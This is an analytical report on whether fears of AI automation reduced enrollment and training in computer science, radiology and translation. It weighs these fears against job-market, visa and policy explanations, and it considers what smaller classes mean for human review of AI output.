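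Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting year. The University of Tennessee had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch (2026). Enrollment in 2025 was 17 percent lower than in 2024 but 91 percent higher than in 2015. A comparison of 2025 with 2017 mostly reflects the boom that came before the decline, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first five of those eight years.

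Engineering accounts for much of the rest. It grew by 7.3 percent in fall 2025, almost as fast as computer science shrank. Eckhardt and Goldschlag put both fields among the most exposed, so a student who switches from computer science to engineering does not change their total for exposed fields. In the Goldman Sachs index, that student moves to a safer field. The two measures treat engineers differently because only the Goldman Sachs index tries to measure whether AI would replace them.

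Light's count also differs because it measures course enrollments rather than majors. Fortune describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University who added a minor in AI, and professors at many colleges who are busier than ever teaching AI to students from other departments. These students are included in course enrollments but not in counts of computing majors, so interest in computing may have fallen less than the number of majors.

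When Eckhardt and Goldschlag compare only 2024 with 2025, their result is closer to those of the other two analyses. More exposed degrees grew more slowly, though the estimate is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The three analyses are therefore compatible. Exposed fields had grown in earlier years, and students moved slightly away from them after 2024.

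This general shift is too small to explain the fall in computer science. Computer science is near the top of Light's scale, but even a field two standard deviations above the average would have lost only about 3 percent over three years. Computing majors at four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent in a single year. Part of Light's estimate reflects a move away from English and other writing-heavy subjects that began long before ChatGPT. So most of the decline in computer science must have causes that do not apply equally to other exposed fields. One could be a belief that AI threatens programmers in particular, which an index of exposed tasks would not capture. Another is that beginners in computing were already struggling to find work.

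### Jobs that had already gone

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on young workers, using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs.

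Government records are consistent with this. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent during the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, with hiring dropping almost immediately.

Neither study proves that AI caused the losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and that exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The Census paper estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Morgan Frank and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of their 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Eckhardt and Goldschlag report that Frank and colleagues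 also found that graduates whose courses were highly exposed to AI earned more and found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the trouble in computing has little to do with AI. *The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?* (Ovide and Van Dam, 2026) mentions a large supply of new graduates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark* (Wilkie-Rogers, 2026) adds that starting salaries in computer science have lost much of their lead over other technical majors, while the premium in finance and mechanical engineering has risen.

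The jobs had disappeared before students chose their majors, and for the question of anticipation, that timing matters more than the cause. Jobs already lost could explain the whole decline in computer science enrollment, without any effect from forecasts. Conzelmann and colleagues, in the study described earlier, estimated that a 1 percent change in employers' demand for graduates in a major changes the number of degrees by about 1.3 percent. At that rate, the 15 percent gap in young people's employment in July 2025 implies a fall of about 20 percent, more than twice what four-year colleges reported that autumn. The calculation is rough because the 15 percent covers all exposed occupations, not just computing, and because students take years to respond fully.

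The timing is also consistent with students reacting to what happens to older students. In the departments that the Computing Research Association follows, the number of new computer science majors kept rising until 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT and the start of the drop in hiring. However, AI became much better at programming in those two years, so students may also have become more pessimistic about the future.

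Goldman Sachs's results come closest to separating the two. The decline in enrollment was concentrated in majors where a high risk of displacement coincided with weak job growth. If students acted only on forecasts, enrollment should have fallen in every high-risk major, including those where graduates still find jobs easily. The pattern suggests that AI's expected effects deter students mainly when the job market already looks bad. The same economists think students are reacting faster than in the past because AI's threat to jobs is so prominent, but they do not test this with their data.

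### Visas, loans and new degrees

Graduate enrollment is a poor measure of what American students expect, because most graduate students in computing come from abroad. In 2023, only 34.7 percent were citizens or permanent residents, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences master's and doctoral student demographics*. The number of students on temporary visas starting full-time master's programs in science, engineering and health fell 32.5 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026).

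If computing lost the same share of new foreign students, and half of its foreign students are new in any year, its foreign enrollment would fall by about 16 percent and its total graduate enrollment by about 11 percent. That would account for most of the 14.0 percent drop that the Clearinghouse counted. The Computing Research Association likewise thinks tighter visas are a more plausible explanation than waning interest among Americans for a 26 percent drop in computer science master's enrollment, though it also points to large earlier classes that had finished their degrees.

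Visas matter much less for undergraduates. About 13 percent of computer science undergraduates in the association's survey were foreign. The number of new foreign students at American colleges fell 17 percent in fall 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Foreign enrollment at U.S. colleges holds steady despite Trump's visa crackdown* (2025). New students are roughly a quarter of undergraduates, so a drop of that size would reduce total undergraduate enrollment in computer science by about half a percent.

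Limits on federal loans apply to graduate students, so they cannot explain the undergraduate decline either. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists the loan limits, affordability and uncertainty about AI as pressures on enrollment. Master's enrollment in all fields fell by 3.7 percent in fall 2026. The limits probably matter less in computing than in other fields because foreign students generally cannot get federal loans.

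New degrees in data science and data analytics explain more of the fall. The federal classification of majors had no separate categories for them until 2020, and it now counts both as interdisciplinary fields outside computer science. Ovide and Van Dam report that the two majors grew from a few hundred students in 2020 to more than 35,000 in fall 2025, an average gain of about 7,000 a year. Computer science lost about 54,000 students in 2025. Even if the two majors gained 14,000 students that year, twice their average, and drew them all from computer science, they would account for only about a quarter of the loss.

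Other new majors are harder to count because the national figures include some of the new degrees in AI, robotics and cybersecurity under computer science and others elsewhere. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* reports that computer science enrollment in the University of California system fell by 6 percent in 2025. San Diego was the only campus that grew and the only one with a separate AI major. In the Taulbee Survey, the number of new bachelor's students across computer science, computer engineering and information programs rose by only 1.2 percent in 2025. That figure comes from a different set of departments than the 12.9 percent fall in new computer science majors, so the difference between them does not measure relabeling. Still, the difference suggests that many students who avoided the computer science degree chose to study computing.

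### How much is left for anticipation

Among undergraduates at four-year colleges in fall 2025, moves into data science probably account for 7,000 to 14,000 of the 54,000-student fall in computer science, and a decline in foreign students probably accounts for up to about 4,000. That leaves around 40,000 students, or 6 of the 8.1 percentage points, as an upper limit on anticipatory skill disinvestment. The lower limit is zero, because weak hiring could explain the entire remaining fall.

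Crowding in the field also accounts for some of the remaining decline. Gavin O'Malley, a first-year student at Rice University, told Ovide and Van Dam that competition from other applicants was probably the largest reason for choosing mechanical engineering over computer science. Jokes on social media about unemployed programmers also played a part. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed high school students and found that 79 percent thought the rise of generative AI had not affected whether they would study computing. The other 21 percent could include some students whom AI attracted to the field.

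Some evidence suggests that anticipation played a part. Wilkie-Rogers finds the steepest decline in the top computer science programs, whose graduates presumably have the best chance of finding work even in a weak market. If students were responding only to current unemployment, those in the top programs should have been the last to leave. But they can also switch most easily to another well-paid major. At Princeton, computer science fell behind electrical and computer engineering, financial engineering and mechanical engineering. Carnegie Mellon's highly ranked program, however, has kept its enrollment steady.

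If anticipation of automation accounted for a quarter of the remainder, it would have kept about 10,000 students out of computing in 2025, or 1.5 percent of the total. The quarter is a guess, and the records are also consistent with a much larger or smaller share. A recovery in the hiring of young programmers would make the share clearer, because students who had left because of the job market should then return, as they did after the dot-com bust.

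The preliminary figures for fall 2026 do not distinguish between the two explanations. The 12.4 percent drop is larger than the one in 2025, but the gap in young people's employment had also widened, from 15 percent to 19 percent, so both explanations predict a faster decline.

### What a smaller class means for code review

The decline starts from a high level. Four-year colleges awarded about five times as many computer science degrees in 2024 as in 2008, so the graduating class would have to shrink by 80 percent to return to its 2008 size. If enrollment fell by 12.4 percent every year, that would take about 12 years. Even after the drop, the departments that the Computing Research Association follows had 19 percent more new majors in 2025 than in 2020.

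A class a fifth smaller than the record one would still add many people who can read code. The number of people with a computer science degree should keep growing for years, because the graduating classes now reaching retirement were much smaller. Students who move to data science or electrical engineering also learn to program, though perhaps not enough to judge the security of an operating system. The drop matters more in doctoral programs, because their graduates go on to teach the subject and do the most specialized work. The number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15 percent in 2025.

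How many good reviewers the field loses also depends on which students leave. Theo Urban, a senior majoring in AI at Carnegie Mellon, suggested to Ovide and Van Dam that people who choose computer science now may do it for love of coding rather than for the career. If those who leave were mainly interested in the pay, the field may lose fewer good reviewers than the enrollment figures imply. But the steep decline at top programs suggests that strong students are leaving too.

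What students learn may matter more than how many enroll. Light points out that students in fields exposed to AI can most easily have it do their coursework, so they may not acquire the skill and their teachers may not notice. In a sample of syllabi from 25 colleges, fewer than 1 percent mentioned AI tools before fall 2022, and more than half had a policy on them by fall 2025. But teachers changed their assessments only a little. The share of the grade based on essays fell by about a tenth, and more exposed fields changed only slightly more than others.

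If the 2025 class of 32,266 computer science graduates had been a fifth smaller, it would have had about 25,800 people. If the class had stayed the same size but 30 percent of graduates had relied on AI so heavily that they could not find errors in its code, only about 22,600 could review it. The 30 percent is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real share.

Most graduates also need practice at work before they can review complex code, and employers are hiring fewer beginners. In a separate survey by the Computing Research Association, 66 percent of respondents said their computing graduates were struggling to find jobs, according to ICEF Monitor. Suppose 100 graduates compete for 70 junior programming jobs. If 20 of them had chosen another major, employers could still fill all 70 jobs, and just as many people would become experienced reviewers. The smaller class would reduce the supply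 of reviewers only if hiring recovered to more than 80 jobs before enrollment did.

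## Radiology after the 2016 forecast of its end

A fall in student interest need not reduce the number of people trained in radiology, as it does in computer science, because American hospitals have a limited number of training places and usually attract more applicants than they can take. Radiology also had an early and very public forecast of its end, which students and hospitals have now had ten years to act on.

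Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the forecast in October 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, quotes him as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to The New Republic, Hinton called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists in five years or less. He said it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

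### How Hinton revised the forecast

Hinton has since postponed his forecast without withdrawing it. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he expected AI to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. Two months later, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been wrong by "about a factor of three" and partly blamed the conservatism of the medical professions.

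In June 2026, Hinton gave two more reasons in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). When reading a scan becomes cheaper, doctors order more scans, so faster radiologists still have plenty to read. He had also based his picture of the profession on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

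Gans separates the prediction that machines will take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training people, which depends on much that a computer scientist may not know and on who receives it. If the five-year forecast was off by a factor of three, the deadline would move from 2021 to 2031. A medical graduate who chose radiology in 2016 would have finished training in 2022 and practiced for nine years by the later deadline. A student who entered college in 2016 would finish training in 2030, only a year before it. So even if the revised date is right, the advice was poor for the graduate, though it may have been reasonable for the college student.

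### What medical students said

Many medical students said that AI put them off radiology. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools. Among respondents, 49.2 percent agreed that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology, and 27.1 percent disagreed. In the United States, Park and colleagues surveyed just over 150 students, and nearly half said that AI had made them less enthusiastic about radiology.

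But that half of medical students may include many who were never going to become radiologists, since someone who always wanted to be a surgeon can truthfully say that AI has made a career in radiology less likely. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 students in São Paulo, of whom 75 had never considered radiology. Of the 26 who had, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI and 7 for other reasons.

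Larger surveys found smaller losses among interested students. Reeder and Lee surveyed students at 32 American medical schools and found that AI deterred one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first. Sit and colleagues cite a Canadian survey of 322 students in which AI discouraged one in six of those interested in radiology from applying.

The British figure may also be high because Sit and colleagues recruited partly through social media, which could attract students with strong views about AI. The 45 students in their sample who had some teaching on AI were more willing to consider radiology. They may have learned about the technology's limits, or they may have sought out the teaching because they were already interested in radiology.

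Two surveys in Saudi Arabia suggest that students' interest in radiology did not collapse after the 2016 forecast. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) found that 26 percent of 476 students surveyed in April 2019 placed radiology among their top three specialties. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Preference of Radiology* found that 28 percent of 491 students at Jazan University did so in 2023. The comparison is weak because the earlier survey covered several universities.

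### What applicants did

Final-year medical students in the United States apply to hospital training programs and rank those they would accept. The programs rank the applicants, and the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs an algorithm, known as the Match, that pairs them. The table shows the result for diagnostic radiology, the specialty that interprets scans. The numbers of places come from NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026) and, before 2022, from APDR, the association of radiology program directors. The last column is based on APDR's comparison of places with applicants, and the 2026 figure uses an early count.

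| Year | Places | Unfilled after the Match | Applicants per 100 places (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 180 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 | 165 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 | 155 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 | 165 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 | 190 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 | 200 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 | 190 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 20 | 175 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 | 160 |

A deeper slump in students' interest came before Hinton's forecast. In 2014, 81 radiology training places went unfilled, up from 6 in 2010, according to *81 unfilled radiology spots this year*, a thread on a medical students' forum. One participant blamed the job market, as does Diagnostic Imaging, which reports that doctors were ordering fewer scans, that radiology jobs had been hard to find since the recession, and that students' interest follows the job market with a delay of about two years. Interest then recovered, and Futela, Malhotra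 and colleagues find in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after the forecast.

If the forecast deterred students, the effect should be clearest among those who heard it early in medical school. Those who started in the fall of 2016 normally graduated in 2020, the year with the fewest applicants per place and the most unfilled places in the table. Radiology Business' *Diagnostic radiology applicants significantly less likely to 'match' than peers* describes a study that also suggests competition was weak that year. Radiology applicants were more likely to match than the average American senior in 2020, but less likely in 2018 and 2022.

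Judging by APDR's ratios, the number of applicants fell by about a tenth between 2018 and 2020. The surveys suggest a somewhat larger fall, of one in six, but the two estimates are close enough for both to be roughly right. The dip did not last, and by 2023, two years after Hinton's original deadline, there were about two applicants for every place.

### The decline since 2023

The number of applicants to diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5 percent between 2023 and 2026, according to APDR. Radiologists were scarce throughout those years, and a fall in applications while jobs are plentiful is consistent with anticipatory skill disinvestment. The decline also began shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

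Some other obvious explanations for the fall in applications do not fit well. The number of active applicants in all specialties of the Match rose by 12 percent from 2023 to 2026. Stricter visa rules could deter foreign doctors, but they would not explain why, as APDR reports, applications fell further from their peak among students and graduates of American MD programs (18.9 percent) than among graduates of foreign medical schools (12.5 percent). Applicants to interventional radiology rose from 449 to 512. Interventional radiologists use imaging to guide procedures inside the body, which AI seems less likely to take over soon.

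Other evidence weighs against AI as the cause of the fall in applicants. The fall started from an unusually high peak, and the number of applicants in 2026 was probably still about 5 percent higher than in 2020. The fall also slowed just as AI was improving quickly. APDR's figures imply a drop of about 12 percent over the two years to 2025, followed by one of 3.8 percent in 2026. About 85 percent of diagnostic radiology places start a year after medical school. The number of people who ranked at least one program offering such places fell only 1 percent, from 1,759 in 2025 (AuntMinnie, 2025) to 1,741 in 2026.

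A change in the application system may also have contributed. Applicants can now send a limited number of signals to the programs they like most, which may discourage people who would have applied to radiology only as a backup. The average program received 33 percent fewer applications in 2026 than in 2023, but much of that drop occurred because signals led each applicant to apply to fewer programs, so the figure overstates any loss of interest in radiology.

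These counts don't show why people chose other specialties. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline. The best evidence for this is the contrast with interventional radiology, but hospitals were also adding interventional places quickly.

### Why fewer applicants did not mean fewer radiologists

The number of applicants fell by about 15 percent, but the number who matched into diagnostic radiology rose by 5 percent, from 1,176 in 2023 to 1,238 in 2026. Hospitals had added places, and the smaller pool of applicants still filled 97.6 percent of the total. The final figure is probably higher, because unmatched applicants can take leftover places in a supplementary round. Across all specialties, that round raised the share of filled places from 93.5 percent to 99.3 percent in 2026.

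The number of unfilled places can be predicted by comparing the expected number of places with the number of applicants. APDR did this before the 2026 Match and forecast 30 to 40 unfilled places; there were 30. Even a much larger fall in interest would leave most places filled, as 2014 shows. Only 1,227 applicants preferred radiology that year, for 1,176 places, according to official figures in *New 2014 NRMP Charting Outcomes* (UCLA2014, 2014). About 93 percent of places still filled.

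A smaller pool does change who enters. The table gives the backgrounds of people who matched into diagnostic radiology. Graduates of osteopathic schools hold a different medical degree from MD graduates but can practice in the same specialties.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year students at American MD schools | 824 | 825 |
| Final-year students at American osteopathic schools | 132 | 177 |
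| Earlier graduates of American MD schools | 100 | 64 |
| Others, mostly graduates of foreign medical schools | 120 | 172 |
| Total | 1,176 | 1,238 |

Final-year MD students took about the same number of places as before, so the growth came from other groups. Other applicants also took more of the places in the earlier slump, when the number of American seniors who matched into radiology fell from 883 in 2011 to 768 in 2014. New radiologists may be no worse as a result, since they all complete the same kind of residency. But programs have fewer people to choose from, and if the students who left were unusually good at judging difficult scans, a count of filled places would not show the loss.

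If hospitals, rather than students, acted on the forecast, the number of training places would fall. *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room* (Postal, 2026) retells a story from social media about a senior radiologist who opposed taking new residents, arguing that they would be unable to compete with AI by the time they graduated. Most of the radiologists who replied laughed at the idea, and hospitals as a group have not acted on it. From 2022 to 2026, hospitals increased the combined number of diagnostic and interventional radiology places by 14 percent, about the same as the 13 percent increase across all specialties.

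When radiologists are scarce, higher pay can attract more applicants. But training places are limited, so higher pay cannot produce more radiologists unless hospitals find the money and staff to train them.

### A shortage despite AI

In 2024 The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with scans at some centers backlogged for months. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the shortage continued in November 2026 as the number of scans grew. Gans reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, making radiology the second-highest-paid medical specialty in the country. That was 48 percent more than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so the real gain was roughly a tenth.

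Nearly all training places filled, so a lack of applicants can explain little of the shortage. Demand for radiologists grew faster than the number of training places. At the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, the number of radiologists rose from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. By then, the clinic was using more than 250 AI models in radiology.

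AI use and the hiring of radiologists can both increase, partly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to an estimate Gans quotes. Radiologists also oversee scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. If AI halved the time spent on diagnosis, it would free a sixth of the working day. A 20 percent increase in patients would fill that time if the other tasks grew in proportion.

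AI does not always save radiologists time. Yee (2026) mentions in *Week in Review* a study of chest scans in which AI helped radiologists flag more lung nodules but did not make them faster. Most models in use in 2025 checked one type of image for a single finding, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

AI tools for radiology are taking on a wider range of tasks. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI could measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and flag findings a doctor might miss, and some systems drafted preliminary interpretations. Wu warns that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

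Leaving easy scans to AI is a problem for training because residents learn from them. As a second-year resident pointed out in the New Republic, scans become easy only after a doctor has read thousands of them. If AI took over the easy ones, hospitals could fill every residency place and still produce radiologists who were less able to check the AI's work.

### Whether the forecast reduced supply

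Hinton's forecast does not seem to have meaningfully reduced the number of radiologists. Even if it caused every unfilled training place from 2018 to 2021, that would be 80 of about 4,500 places, or 1.8 percent. About as many went unfilled in 2014 alone, probably because of the job market. If hospitals had followed his advice to stop training radiologists, about 10,400 people who matched into diagnostic radiology from 2018 to 2026 would not have trained in it.

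The New Republic's author knew at least a few people who chose other work because of predictions like the 2016 forecast. Others stayed in radiology but planned to take the highest-paying job available and save money before AI replaced them. If many did so, teaching hospitals, which often pay less than private practices, could find it harder to recruit the people who train residents.

Most fields are less protected against a scare than radiology. If radiology had accepted everyone who applied, a 15.5 percent fall in applicants would have meant 15.5 percent fewer trainees. Computer science programs with open seats are in roughly that position. Medical students also choose a specialty late, and those who avoid radiology still become doctors. A student who gives up on a language at 18 may never acquire the skills needed to review translations.

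Law and liability also kept radiologists employed, contrary to the forecast. American regulators require a new approval when a company retrains a model, and insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients. Hospitals therefore had reason to keep hiring radiologists even for scans that AI could read well. In fields where customers can accept a machine's work without a professional's signature, jobs may disappear sooner, and students who avoid those fields may be right about their own prospects.

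In the decade after Hinton's 2016 forecast, students were also reacting to AI that was still narrow. Students choosing a specialty in 2026 have seen systems that draft reports, so a similar forecast could deter more of them than Hinton's did. Radiology has enough surplus applicants to absorb some of that loss, but a translation program that already struggles to fill its seats does not.

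## Translation after machine translation became good

Many translation programs lack radiology's surplus of applicants, and universities in the United States and China have been closing language and translation programs.

### Five languages lost at Monterey

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, founded in 1955, trains translators, who work with written text, and interpreters, who work with speech. Its graduates have interpreted for the United Nations, the World Bank and the US Department of Defense. On August 28, 2025, Ian Baucom, the president of Middlebury College, which owns the institute, announced that its graduate programs in Monterey would end by June 2027 and that the students arriving in fall 2025 would be the last.

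In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, Baucom called this a financial decision, citing 15 years of fluctuating enrollment, a steep decline after the pandemic, and several years of large deficits. His statement does not mention AI. Monterey County Weekly reported that the institute had 446 students in June 2024, aimed for 680 by 2028, and faced a projected deficit of $8.7 million. These figures cover the whole institute, which also teaches subjects such as nuclear nonproliferation and environmental policy.

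The translation classes had also been short of students. Stephanie Cooper, who taught French translation and interpretation there, told the newspaper that the school had gradually cut funding over 10 to 15 years because classrooms were not full enough. Tuition was $24,935 a semester, or almost $100,000 for a two-year degree. The share of students on scholarships in the Chinese program rose from 14 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2024, which suggests the school had to offer discounts to fill seats.

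AI may have made this worse by making prospective students worry about jobs. Rasmusson's *Inside the Fight to Save Middlebury Institute of International Studies* lists it as one possible factor, alongside the pandemic and a drop in foreign visitors to the United States. But classes were already too small in 2015, years before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have started the problem.

In August 2026, Soka University of America, a Californian university with 480 undergraduates, announced that it would take over the campus. From fall 2027, it will teach translation and interpretation between Chinese and English, interpretation between Spanish and English, and localization (adapting products such as software for foreign markets). The degree programs in French, German, Russian, Japanese and Korean will end. Soka University of America's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* also lists a master's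 degree in interpretation for diplomats and executives. The degree is open to all languages, but only to students whose employers pay.

Rasmusson overstated the loss by writing, before the sale, that the United States would lose its only translation and interpretation program if the institute disappeared. Kent State University in Ohio still offers a master's degree in translation and has added a concentration in technology. The country is mainly losing a range of languages at Monterey.

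### Closures in China

Chinese universities are closing language programs on a much larger scale, partly because the government told them to reorganize. Between 2021 and 2025, they ended or suspended 12,200 undergraduate programs in all fields and opened 10,200 new ones, according to Flanders-China's *Chinese universities cut 12,000 obsolete degrees to embrace AI*. The cuts were concentrated in foreign languages, arts, humanities and management. *New Wave of University Program Cancellations* (Zhang, 2025) describes a 2023 government plan that called for changes to about 20 percent of programs by 2025 and required universities to eliminate any program that had admitted nobody for five years in a row.

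Many universities dropped language majors before generative AI could have been the cause. From 2018 to 2022, 109 universities did so, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese foreign language majors face uncertain future as AI replaces basic skills* (2025). Twenty-six dropped Japanese, 21 dropped English and 10 dropped Korean. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of that period.

China had also expanded language teaching, from 200 universities with foreign language programs in 1999 to more than 600 in 2010. Restrictions on private tutoring later removed many of the jobs that English graduates used to take, and in 2023 only 52 percent of language graduates found work related to their major. With English departments producing more than 100,000 graduates a year, some closures probably reduced a glut without threatening the supply of good translators.

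The closures since 2023 are more plausibly a response to AI, and some affect specialized training. In 2024, the University of International Business and Economics and Beijing Language and Culture University suspended admissions to several master's programs, including Japanese translation and Italian interpretation. In December 2026, Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Adjust Foreign Language Schools to Expand Into New Fields* listed AI among the reasons more universities were merging their language schools with other departments. Wuhan Textile University, for example, merged its language school with its school of media. Such mergers don't necessarily end language teaching, but they can make it easier to reduce.

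Ma Liang (2026), in *AI来了，不止外语专业会消失* ("AI is here, and foreign languages won't be the only majors to disappear"), lists six other universities that have merged or reorganized their language schools. Ma, a professor of government at Peking University, considers such changes urgent because demand for translators has dropped, and expects the same to happen to computing schools unless they transform themselves. For computing, the advice rests on a forecast. Ma also expects top specialists to remain scarce even if AI leaves people with low or middling skills without suitable jobs. A university that closes a program because its average graduate cannot find work also stops training the few who would have become top specialists.

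Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, sees the speed of central planning as an advantage in developing talent but warns of "overcorrection" (Maxwell School, *Yingyi Ma Speaks With Rest of World About Chinese Universities*, 2026). When one plan guides a whole country, a mistaken forecast about AI can close most of the programs in a field within a few years. If hundreds of American colleges each make their own forecast, some will probably keep a language that others drop.

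### A decline that began before ChatGPT

In the United States, the number of college students taking languages other than English peaked in 2009. By 2021 it had fallen 29.3 percent, according to Modern Language Association figures that Kohli reports in *When translation is instant, does language learning still matter*. Enrollment fell 16.6 percent between 2016 and 2021, so by 2016 it must already have been about 15 percent below its peak. Graduate enrollment seems to have peaked earlier, in 2006.

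DePalma (2026), in *The Quiet Erosion of US Language Capacity*, calls AI an accelerant of the decline, not its cause. DePalma, who founded the language-industry market research firm CSA Research, describes the decline as self-reinforcing. When fewer people enter graduate school, departments employ fewer professors, and fewer students start a doctorate because they see fewer academic jobs. Introductory classes may stay full because colleges require them, while advanced teaching disappears.

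In Britain, similarly, degrees in a single language have declined most sharply, while degrees that combine a language with another subject have been more stable, according to the British Academy analysis that Kohli cites. A student who combines French with law may become a better reviewer of translated contracts than one who studied only French, if the combined degree leaves enough time to learn the language well.

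Fantinuoli, an interpreting researcher at the University of Mainz, dates the fall in student interest across Europe to around 2010 and reports that some departments have closed. He thinks cheap travel and widespread English had already made the profession less glamorous before AI put off the remaining students who were thinking about a career. He is also chief technology officer of KUDO, an interpreting technology company, so he may be inclined to expect a lot from the technology.

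American schools have also cut language classes, which leaves fewer students prepared to major in a language. Jen William, a professor of German at Purdue University, told Kohli that universities can use AI as an excuse for closures that save money. If so, the reasons universities give are a poor guide to the effect of AI. Some may blame AI for closures it didn't cause, and Middlebury may have been influenced by AI without saying so.

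The decline in American language enrollment that began before ChatGPT could partly be a response to machine translation. Google Translate became a phone app in 2010, a year after enrollment peaked. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that improvements in machine translation reduced demand for skills in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German, the five languages they studied. We cannot tell from enrollment totals how much of the decline was due to machine translation, because school cuts and tight university budgets would also have reduced enrollment.

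### What happened to translators' jobs

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found that translators' employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. To test whether the tool caused the difference, they used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in Google Translate use that should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for effects where the tool should have had none. Frey estimates that the United States added about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without machine translation.

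Better machine translation at first only slowed growth in the number of translators, and the decline came later. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably done worse. On large online marketplaces, the number of new translation projects fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Qiao and colleagues in which freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after the release.

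A student in 2026 can therefore avoid translation because of its current pay, without forecasting anything, and a university can likewise close a program because its graduates cannot find work. Most of the retreat from translation since 2022 could be a response to job losses that have already happened, so the field is weak evidence that people and institutions stop investing in skills because they expect automation. The older program closures may have even less to do with such expectations.

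Some language jobs have held up better. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy. But someone who manages translation software may not be able to judge a translation from Korean.

### Post-editing as a way of reviewing AI

By 2024, post-editing had become the dominant way of producing translations, according to an industry report cited in Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?* So translators have more experience than most other professionals of correcting a machine's drafts for a living.

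A post-editor has to check the machine's translation against the original to do the job well. Suppose a machine translates an instruction to take tablets before meals as "take the tablets after meals". The sentence is fluent and sensible, so a reader who sees only the translation has no reason to doubt it. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that this kind of checking is "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

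Post-editing also pays much less. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, said that a large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it introduced post-editing. To earn the same per hour, a translator has to get through 3.3 times as much video. A translator who checks so carefully that the work takes as long as before earns 70 percent less per hour. Another translator said that agencies handling legal, financial and academic texts had cut their rates per word by about half.

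These rates reward people for checking quickly, and a client who cannot read the original may never notice what they missed. Many experienced translators told the newspaper they refuse post-editing work and less experienced people are taking it on. Kent State cites an industry survey in which experienced freelancers were leaving. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* mentions claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, where these practices are especially common, but calls the reports of departures anecdotal.

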